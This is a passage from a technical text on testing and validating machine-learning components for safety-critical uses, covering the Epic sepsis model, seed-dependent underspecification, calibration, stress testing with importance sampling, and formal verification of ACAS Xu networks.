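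In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic disputed the conclusions, arguing that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. It also said the researchers had left out the tuning required before deployment and had picked a threshold that produced more false alarms. MedCity News (2021) reported that Epic also cited a preprint from University of Colorado Health in which the model was more accurate than the existing early warning score.

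The complaint about the threshold is weak, because AUC does not depend on a threshold and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The Colorado result is compatible with Michigan's, since a model can perform poorly and still outperform a worse scoring method. The point about tuning is more serious, because the Michigan test did not show how well a locally adjusted model could perform.

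Using 77,582 stays at the same medical centre, Kamran and colleagues later found that the result depended heavily on which scores they counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also dropped scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from records of what clinicians had already noticed, though some of the fall may be because the earliest scores rest on fewer test results.

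The sepsis model's performance also varied by hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the model at nine hospitals in one study. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

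Epic's figures were too high for some of its models, but not all. Patel and colleagues gathered 22 studies of these models. The sepsis model had a pooled AUC of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. The end-of-life care model had a pooled AUC of 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89, but the general deterioration model had 0.79, compared with 0.80. Results differed so much between sites that none of these averages reliably predicts how a model will perform at a particular hospital.

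Epic replaced the model with a second version in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, work on it had begun in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. All four health systems had tuned the new model, so the study cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of the redesign.

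The threshold still did not transfer between sites. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those settings, 13 percent of flagged encounters at Michigan and 25 percent at Emory involved sepsis. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

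Two models with the same held-out score can also perform very differently on new data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models with about the same held-out performance. Developers can't tell these models apart by their scores, so which one they get depends on an arbitrary choice. This is often the choice of random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

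In a simple model of an epidemic, different parameter values can fit the early data equally well but predict very different peaks. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data reveal this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. But the first pair leads to a peak at which about 30 percent of the population is infected, and the second to a peak of about 4.5 percent.

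D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The standard deviation varied with the type of damage and was only 0.3 points on brightened images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones.

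Ginjala and colleagues found a similar pattern in a current speech recogniser. They further trained six copies of an existing model on 460 hours of clean recordings, each with a different random seed. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The version with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

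More varied training data reduced the problem. Ginjala and colleagues used 30 measures of unequal performance between groups of speakers to compare the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses audio. After training on 460 hours of clean speech, the seed had the larger effect on 23 of the 30 measures. After training on 960 hours that included more difficult speech, it had the larger effect on only six. The amount of data alone does not explain this drop, because variation between seeds grew when they increased the clean speech from 100 to 460 hours. The experiment was too small to show how much of the improvement came from variety.

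The Wilson interval does not include variation between seeds, because it describes one trained model. That makes it the right interval for a component whose exact weights will go into the car. If developers retrain with a new seed before release, they need to repeat the tests, including those on slices. To compare designs, they need to train each one more than once. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes this point for medical imaging, where variation between seeds means that more evidence is needed to call one model better than another.

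Training several copies also gives developers a check that needs no labels. Pairs of the ResNet copies disagreed on about 25 percent of ordinary images, but on 51 percent of images of the same kinds of objects in unusual settings. Frequent disagreement is a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. Agreement is less informative, because every copy may have learned the same shortcut.

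### Calibration

Many components output a confidence along with each answer, and other parts of the system rely on it. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. For a model that gives each patient a probability $s(x)$ of disease, this means

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid s(x) = p) = p$$

Of the patients scored at 20 percent, about 20 percent should have the disease. To check this, developers sort the test cases into bins by score. In each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ of the $n$ cases, they compare the average score $\bar s_b$ with the share of patients who have the disease, $\bar y_b$. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

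$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar y_b - \bar s_b\right|$$

AUC cannot reveal poor calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks cases. If a software error halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 20 percent risk would appear to have a 10 percent risk. A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat, for example if it gives every patient the hospital's average risk.

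Overall calibration can hide a bad slice just as overall accuracy can. If the detector with the 1 percent failure rate reported 99 percent confidence on every image, it would be perfectly calibrated on the whole test set but right only 70 percent of the time in heavy rain. A decision component that weighted each video frame by the detector's confidence would give frames from heavy rain far too much weight.

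Calibration can also fail on new equipment. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, again varying only the random start. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. Developers can correct such errors by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. They need labelled images from the new camera to fit the curve, and further images to test the result.

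### How a test set wears out

Each time developers act on a test score, the test data influence the model a little more. Suppose they try 20 versions of the detector, all with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and keep the one with the fewest failures on the same 10,000 images. If the versions fail independently, the chosen version will show a failure rate of about 0.8 percent by luck alone. The error is larger on small subsets of the test data. If all 20 versions truly fail on 30 percent of heavy-rain images, the lowest failure rate measured on the 50 rain images will be about 18 percent. Real versions share many of their failures, which makes the effect smaller, but *Which Leakage Types Matter?* still found a measurable effect.

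Repairs cause the same problem. Once developers know that the detector fails in heavy rain, they will add rain images and retrain until it passes. Passing on the same 50 images is then weak evidence, because the developers were working towards that result. They need new images from other storms. This is another reason to hold back a further dataset, as Picardi and colleagues do, and to record every use of the test set.

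Whoever holds the test data can also limit which results the developers see. Developers who see only a pass or fail have much less to tune against than those who see a list of failed images, but they learn much less about what to repair.

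## Searching for inputs that make the component fail

A held-out test set contains only the inputs that someone collected. Developers can also search for failures by altering those inputs or generating new ones in a simulator. They need at least one failure caused by a design error to repair it, but to decide whether the component is safe enough, they need to know how often it will fail in use. A search that makes a simulated truck crash in 95 percent of its runs can be very useful for repairs, but it doesn't show how often the truck would crash in use, because the search looks for conditions that cause crashes.

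Searches for single failures also tend to find similar failures repeatedly. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that these searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space, so ten crashes may all come from one flaw.

### Adding fog

The search that takes the least effort makes one condition steadily worse. Paterson and colleagues add increasing levels of artificial fog to the test images for their stop-sign detector and plot its mAP against the fog level. In their illustrative curve, the mAP falls below the required 0.90 once the level passes 0.5. If fog never gets that thick in normal operation, the developers can argue that the detector is robust enough to fog.

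That argument depends on what 0.5 means on a real road. Suppose the level is the share of the light from the sign that fog replaces with grey. In real fog, this share grows with distance. If $V$ is the visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent, the level for a sign at distance $d$ is

$$\varepsilon(d) = 1 - 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

The detector has to find signs up to 80 metres away. At that distance, a level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. When visibility is 100 metres, the level is 0.91 for a sign 80 metres away and 0.45 for one 20 metres away. If the ODD includes such fog, this detector will not meet its requirement until the car is close to the sign. Adding the same grey to the whole image would not show this, because it obscures near and distant signs equally.

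Real conditions also occur in combination, so Paterson and colleagues add test images that are hard for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. However, the National Academies warn that simple changes to an image often cannot represent a real change in the weather. Fog, for example, also puts droplets on the lens and scatters light from headlamps.

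### Comparing two outputs

When testers add fog to a labelled photograph, the label still gives the right answer. In many other tests, nobody knows the right answer, such as exactly how fast a car should approach a particular junction. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between two outputs. Testers run the component on an input $x$ and on an altered version $T(x)$, and check that $f(x)$ and $f(T(x))$ differ as they should, or match if the alteration shouldn't matter. The bone-age experiment used a test of this kind, since adding a hospital tag to an X-ray should not change the predicted class.

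For example, if testers add a red light to a video of a car approaching a junction, the car should go more slowly than in the original video. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists other relations for driving. A car should slow down if day becomes night, and a car steering around an obstacle should steer the same way if more road users appear. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) applies the idea to vehicles that share sensor data. After testers insert an object into a scene, the system should detect everything it detected before, plus the new object, so nobody has to label the generated scenes by hand.

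Each relation is a small requirement, and it can be wrong. If the added road user is standing where the car was about to steer, the car should change course. An inserted lorry can hide a pedestrian, so even a good detector would lose one of its earlier detections. A relation can also hold when both outputs are wrong, so a detector that misses a pedestrian both before and after the change will pass.

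Writing relations by hand is slow. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to derive them from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. For each driving video, their system picks the relation that fits best and edits the video accordingly. It found up to 20.55 percent more violations than the methods they compared it with. They accept that the edited videos may not look fully realistic, but argue that a car that fails to slow for an added pedestrian is still a safety concern. That is reasonable if the pedestrian looks realistic to people and matches what a camera would record. If the edit left odd textures that made the network fail, the editing tool may be at fault.

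### Guiding a simulator towards a crash

Some failures need a particular sequence of events, which testers are unlikely to hit upon by altering single images. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences in a simulator. At each time step $t$, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance $a_t$, such as an error in a sensor reading or a turn by another vehicle. The algorithm learns from the score of each run, and tries to make that score as high as possible. One version of the score is

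$$\sum_t \log p(a_t) \;-\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ \alpha + c\, d_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(a_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance, $d_{\min}$ is the closest distance between the vehicles, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants. A near miss scores better than a wide miss, which helps the algorithm move towards a collision. The logarithm favours likely disturbances. This matters because a search can almost always reach some failure, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane too late for any design to avoid the crash.

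Lee and colleagues searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They ran 100 searches, each from a different starting position of two aircraft. In 18, the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation found no such case in the same computing time. In the other 82, the researchers could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed a failure. The method needs no knowledge of a system's internal workings, so it also suits trained models, although ACAS X is not one.

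Searches with three aircraft found 25 failures in 100 encounters. Some occurred because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly around it. In these cases, all three received conflicting messages, so none gained vertical separation. The developers knew about this problem and were working on it.

The same method can compare two versions of a system by looking for encounters in which only one of them fails. Lee and colleagues found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not. A search of the same size found 39 on which only the predecessor failed. Developers could use such a comparison after retraining a model, since the new version may fail where the old one succeeded.

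*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while sensor noise distorts the truck's estimate of the vehicle's position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, but the collisions were all much alike.

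They also tried a method that starts from 500 random noise sequences, keeps the 30 percent that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model to produce more like them, and repeats the process. This caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from noise that was much more likely to occur. In four of them, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five were failures of the truck's planning software. Those five are probably more useful to a repair team than the hundreds of similar crashes.

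### Adversarial search

Adversarial search tries to cause a failure, regardless of how likely that failure is. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make a simulated self-driving car crash (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). The network controlled the eight nearest vehicles, which could change speed or lane every tenth of a second, and was rewarded only when the car crashed. Standard training failed because crashes were so rare that almost all the data had nothing to do with them. Training succeeded after the researchers discarded the 99.3 percent of time steps in which no crash was close. In one of the resulting crashes, three vehicles surrounded the car.

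If testers have the model's parameters, they can also attack an image directly. Training uses the slope of the loss to adjust the parameters, and an attack uses it to adjust the pixels. The attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

The result is often a faint pattern that no camera would produce by chance. The National Academies consider robustness to such changes useful against malicious attacks, but say that shifts such as changes in the weather matter more in most applications. An attack that changes a few pixels therefore reveals less about everyday failures than the fog test does.

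### Estimating a rate from a biased search

Importance sampling lets testers cause failures far more often than they occur in use and still estimate the real failure rate. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a situation in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The testers run $n$ situations drawn from $q$, and give each failure the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{failure on } x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

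Suppose a detector misses a stop sign on 1 in 100,000 approaches, always when fog, low sun and a dirty sign coincide. The testers set their simulator to produce this combination 1,000 times more often than real roads do. About 1 in 100 simulated approaches then ends in a failure, so 10,000 tests give about 100 failures. Each failure counts as only 1/1,000, and the estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

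A count of 100 rare failures typically varies by about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ by chance, so a failure rate estimated from it has an error of roughly 10 percent. If one test in 100,000 fails, plain sampling would take about 10 million tests to find 100 failures.

To compute the weights, the testers must know $p$, which here is how often fog, low sun and dirty signs coincide on real roads. If they believe the combination is twice as common as it is, their estimate of the failure rate will be twice the true rate.

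A more dangerous flaw is that the estimated failure rate leaves out any failure region the search never samples. Suppose the detector also misses signs with a certain sticker, on another 1 in 100,000 approaches, and the simulator has no stickers. The true failure rate is now 2 in 100,000, but the testers will still report 1 in 100,000, with an error of about 10 percent.

Adding stickers to the simulator at their real frequency would make the estimate correct on average, but almost every individual estimate would still be badly wrong. The 10,000 tests would have about a 10 percent chance of including a sticker failure. Usually there would be none, and the estimate would stay at half the true rate. If one occurred, it would have a weight of 1 and would raise the estimate to about 11 in 100,000.

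In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) used an artificial problem with two failure regions. A method that found only one region estimated a failure probability about 50 percent too low, while its reported relative error was mostly below 5 percent. They propose estimating an upper bound instead. They assume that if an input is safe, every milder input is safe too, and they count everything else as a possible failure. This assumption may be reasonable for how sharply another car brakes, but it can fail for a neural network, which might recognise a stop sign with a large sticker and miss one with a small sticker.

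Researchers can look for such errors by trying a method on events whose probabilities they already know. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, did this with more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion. The events came from randomness in the output of generative models, so the researchers made them more common by altering the models' weights. Researchers can't check a method this way on a new self-driving car, because they don't know its crash probabilities.

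### Testing a self-driving car in hostile traffic

Feng and colleagues also used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. They built a simulation of ordinary traffic from recordings of human drivers. Then they trained a network to decide when the most dangerous nearby vehicle should make a hostile move, and with what probability. The other vehicles drove normally. The training rewarded the network for the precision of the estimate rather than the number of crashes.

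In the basic experiment, the car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1 of every 6.3 million runs ($1.58 \times 10^{-7}$) in ordinary simulated traffic and about 1 of every 312 ($3.21 \times 10^{-3}$) in hostile traffic. After weighting, the estimate from hostile traffic agreed with the ordinary rate, within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to within 30 percent with 90 percent confidence took 190 million ordinary runs but only about 91,000 hostile ones.

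Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in hostile traffic, but the number of runs needed fell by a factor of only about 2,100 because the crashes had uneven weights. If every crash had the same weight, about 30 crashes would give the required precision, but 91,000 runs produce about 290. When a few crashes have much larger weights than the rest, the estimate depends heavily on those few.

The estimate is unbiased only if the hostile traffic can produce every situation in which the car might crash. When the researchers collected training data using the hostile behaviour still being learned, they underestimated the crash rate. A likely reason is that the data came mostly from the kinds of crashes the traffic could already cause. They avoided this by collecting data with a fixed policy.

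They then drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles, so that crashes did no damage. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. With ordinary traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million runs. Since the other vehicles were virtual, these tests could reveal little about whether the car's cameras recognise real vehicles. The study varied the traffic and the shape of the road but left out weather, so crashes caused by fog would not be counted.

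Related methods are already in industrial use. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing that included practitioners, mentions subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, one run in ten might come within 10 metres of another vehicle, and one in ten of those within 5 metres. After five such steps, the event has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Practitioners considered the large number of variables in driving scenarios a key limitation.

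### When the simulator is wrong

All these estimates describe a simulated world. Lee and colleagues' simulator had sensors without noise and pilots who always followed the system's first instruction after exactly five seconds. It also left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, so sudden dangerous manoeuvres were more common in the simulator than in real flight. The perfect sensors, however, hid any failures that noise would cause. A simulator can therefore both produce false failures and miss real ones.

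Warner and colleagues assumed the largest noise that the sensor's specification would allow, rather than measuring the noise of a real sensor. They argue that the truck should be at least as safe with any sensor that meets the specification, but this argument depends on the form of the noise as well as its size. Their model adds random errors to the position of a vehicle that the truck has already detected, whereas a real sensor can also miss a vehicle completely or place it too far to the left for several seconds. They did not study the gap between simulation and reality.

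Developers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by running the component on matching real and simulated inputs. To test simulated fog, they could photograph road signs on foggy days and record the visibility, add artificial fog of the same density to clear photographs of those signs, and compare the detector's mAP on the two sets. To test a driving simulator, they could rebuild recorded track tests in it and compare when the car brakes and how close it comes to other vehicles. Close agreement on ordinary drives is only weak evidence about near-crashes, for which there are few recordings. Repeating a sample of the simulated failures on a track is a more direct check.

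In their safety case, Paterson and colleagues make a separate claim that the test platform represents the real one well enough. Good test results alone do not support that claim. According to the National Academies, methods for evaluating whole systems in their intended setting are much less developed than those for evaluating a model alone.

Testers also have to decide which failures are worth repairing. Lee and colleagues judged several of the failures they found to be extremely unlikely in operation, such as those in which a pilot flew hard in the opposite direction to the instruction before complying. Alerting pilots earlier could prevent some of the rare collisions, but it would also produce more unnecessary alerts. If no design could have avoided a crash, as with the truck that could not brake hard enough, there may be nothing in the component to repair, but the crash still counts towards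 the whole system's accident rate.

A failure that disappears when testers slightly change the scenario may be an accident of the simulation. Warner and colleagues checked for this by moving the other vehicle's cut-in point 5 metres in each direction. The noise that adaptive stress testing had learned to produce still caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance.

An unrealistic input can expose a design error that also affects realistic inputs. An X-ray with a hospital tag pasted onto it is artificial, but a network that changes its answer because of the tag will do the same with a real tag. Before dismissing a failure on an unrealistic input, testers should remove the input's unrealistic features one at a time and check whether the component still fails.

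## Proving properties for every input in a range

When a search ends without finding a failure, testers can't tell whether the component has none or the search missed one. Formal verification can settle the question for a stated range of inputs, using a program called a verifier that analyzes the trained network's equations. The verifier can prove that a property holds for every input in the range or return a counterexample, an input that violates the property, but it may run out of time before doing either.

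Engineers first turn a requirement into a range of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$. The property is then

$$f_\theta(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For example, the requirement "never report that all is clear when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching" becomes a range $X$ of distances, angles and speeds, and a set $Y$ of allowed network outputs. The verifier searches for an $x$ in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. If it proves that no such $x$ exists, the property holds.

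### A network with two units

Much of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The property is that $y$ must not exceed 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. It is true because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, but a verifier needs a method that also works when nobody can simplify the formula.

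The crudest method bounds each unit separately. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is above the limit, so it doesn't show whether the output can exceed the limit. No input produces an output of 2, because the first unit reaches 1 only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = -1$. The bound is loose because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same $x$.

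Splitting the range at zero fixes this. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the whole range, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.9 instead, the first case would produce a counterexample such as $x = 0.95$.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, keep the input in the formula and replace each bent ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For a unit whose input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the upper line is

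$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the two units are at most $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels the $x$ and gives exactly 1. In larger networks, the linear bounds are usually somewhat loose, so the verifier still has to split the problem into smaller cases.

Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could in principle require $2^{300}$ cases, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, delays splitting. It allows a unit's stored input and output not to match for a while, repairs them as it goes, and splits on a unit only after five repairs. After it had split on about 10 percent of the units, the bounds often determined which side of zero every other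 unit's input was on.

### Forty-five networks for collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had computed a table of the best advisory for each situation, but the table took up more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks could replace it and take up less than 3 MB.

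There are 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It gives every advisory a score, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a network could give a wrong advisory between any two tested points. They wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks it applied to.

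| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
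| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 |
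| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

In all, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and ran out of time on five checks. The completed checks took about ten days of computing.

The properties cover input ranges of very different sizes. Property 3 applies to distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, bearings within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and narrow ranges of heading and speed. That is about one part in 40 million of the range for property 7, which includes every angle and almost every distance and speed. Test inputs drawn evenly from the full range would hardly ever fall within property 3, so the proof adds a lot to such testing, though it doesn't cover an intruder at 1,900 feet.

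Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after one turn they may advise another even when the intruder is far away. The fault was therefore in the specification, which required something the system didn't need, and the counterexamples led people to re-examine it. The explanation is slightly incomplete, because a preference for the previous turn explains why clear of conflict did not rank first, but property 2 fails only if clear of conflict ranks last, behind turns in both directions. The engineers should specify what they do want after a turn advisory and verify that.

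Reluplex found a counterexample to property 8, which exposed a design error in a network. For that input, the network's advice differed from the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the planned remedy was to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so any earlier proof about that network would have to be repeated.

### Counting the violations

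A single counterexample shows that a network can violate a property, but not how often it does. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents an exact method for measuring the share of a property's input range that violates it. The method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any violating input and whether it contains any safe one. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and checks each half the same way, until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. This took three to four hours for small networks with two input variables, and had not finished after 24 hours with five.

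They therefore developed an estimate. In each round, the method samples violating inputs, cuts the region so that about half the sample lies on either side, and keeps one side at random. After many cuts it counts the violations exactly in the small region that remains, then scales the result back up. It also multiplies the result by $2^{-\beta}$, which makes the average estimate slightly too low on purpose. The chance that any one estimate exceeds the true share is then less than $2^{-\beta}$. Taking the lowest of $t$ estimates gives a lower limit that is wrong with probability at most

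$$2^{-\beta t} = 2^{-0.02 \times 350} = 2^{-7} \approx 0.8\%$$

for the values they used. Running the same procedure on safe inputs gives an upper limit.

The method showed that between 2.35 and 5.22 percent of inputs to one ACAS Xu network violate property 2. Each network took about four hours, and the intervals were 2.8 percentage points wide on average, which is too wide to detect rare faults. For property 3, which has no violations, the method could only show that at most 2 or 3 percent of inputs violate it.

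The share treats every input in the range as equally likely, so it is also not a failure rate in use. Property 2 concerns encounters between an aircraft flying faster than the speed of sound at sea level and an intruder more than 10 miles away doing at most 41 miles per hour, which must be very unusual. To estimate how often the violations would occur, engineers would need to weight them by real traffic, as importance sampling does.

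Knowing which inputs violate a property can still be useful. The verifier in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) divided the range for one ACAS Xu property into 262,144 pieces and proved 163,915 of them safe. Marzari and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the unsafe inputs to block unsafe actions during operation.

### When the verifier is wrong

Marzari and colleagues list 34 networks that violate property 2, and Katz and colleagues found 35, but both numbers are probably too high. According to Wang and colleagues, a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples on two safe networks. Removing those reduces Katz and colleagues' count to 33. One network on Marzari and colleagues' list also looks safe, because their own estimate for it starts at zero and a different verifier they ran proved the property. Removing it also leaves 33.

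Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at intervals and rebuilt the equations when it grew too large, but they said this did not guarantee correct answers. Wang and colleagues instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can only make the bounds looser.

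Engineers can easily catch a false counterexample by running the network on that input and checking the output. A false proof is much worse because it doesn't give them an input to test.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, provides some evidence on how often verifiers go wrong. It gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, the tools in second and third place had none, and NeuralSAT, in fourth, had 94. One unfinished tool had 955, which its developer blamed partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is largely AI-written, and its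 developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

These counts probably miss some false proofs. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a violation only if the tool that reported it supplies a valid counterexample. If every tool misses the counterexample, a false proof passes as correct. Two benchmarks address this with artificial problems, including some with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

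### What current verifiers can handle

The 2025 competition had 25 sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN also won that year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 30 sets. In its main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

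ACAS Xu has become an easy case. Wang and colleagues had already settled property 7 in under ten minutes, and checked property 6 in 1.5 seconds where Reluplex took 61 hours. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. Other sets remain harder:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
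| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 21 | 95% |
| Small images, short time limit | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 84% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |

The difficulty of a proof depends on the number of inputs and the width of their ranges as well as the number of parameters. The networks that generate images of a vehicle have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each confined to a small range. The networks that sort photographs into 100 classes are much smaller but have 3,072 inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel. Proofs take longer over wider ranges. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advisory, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

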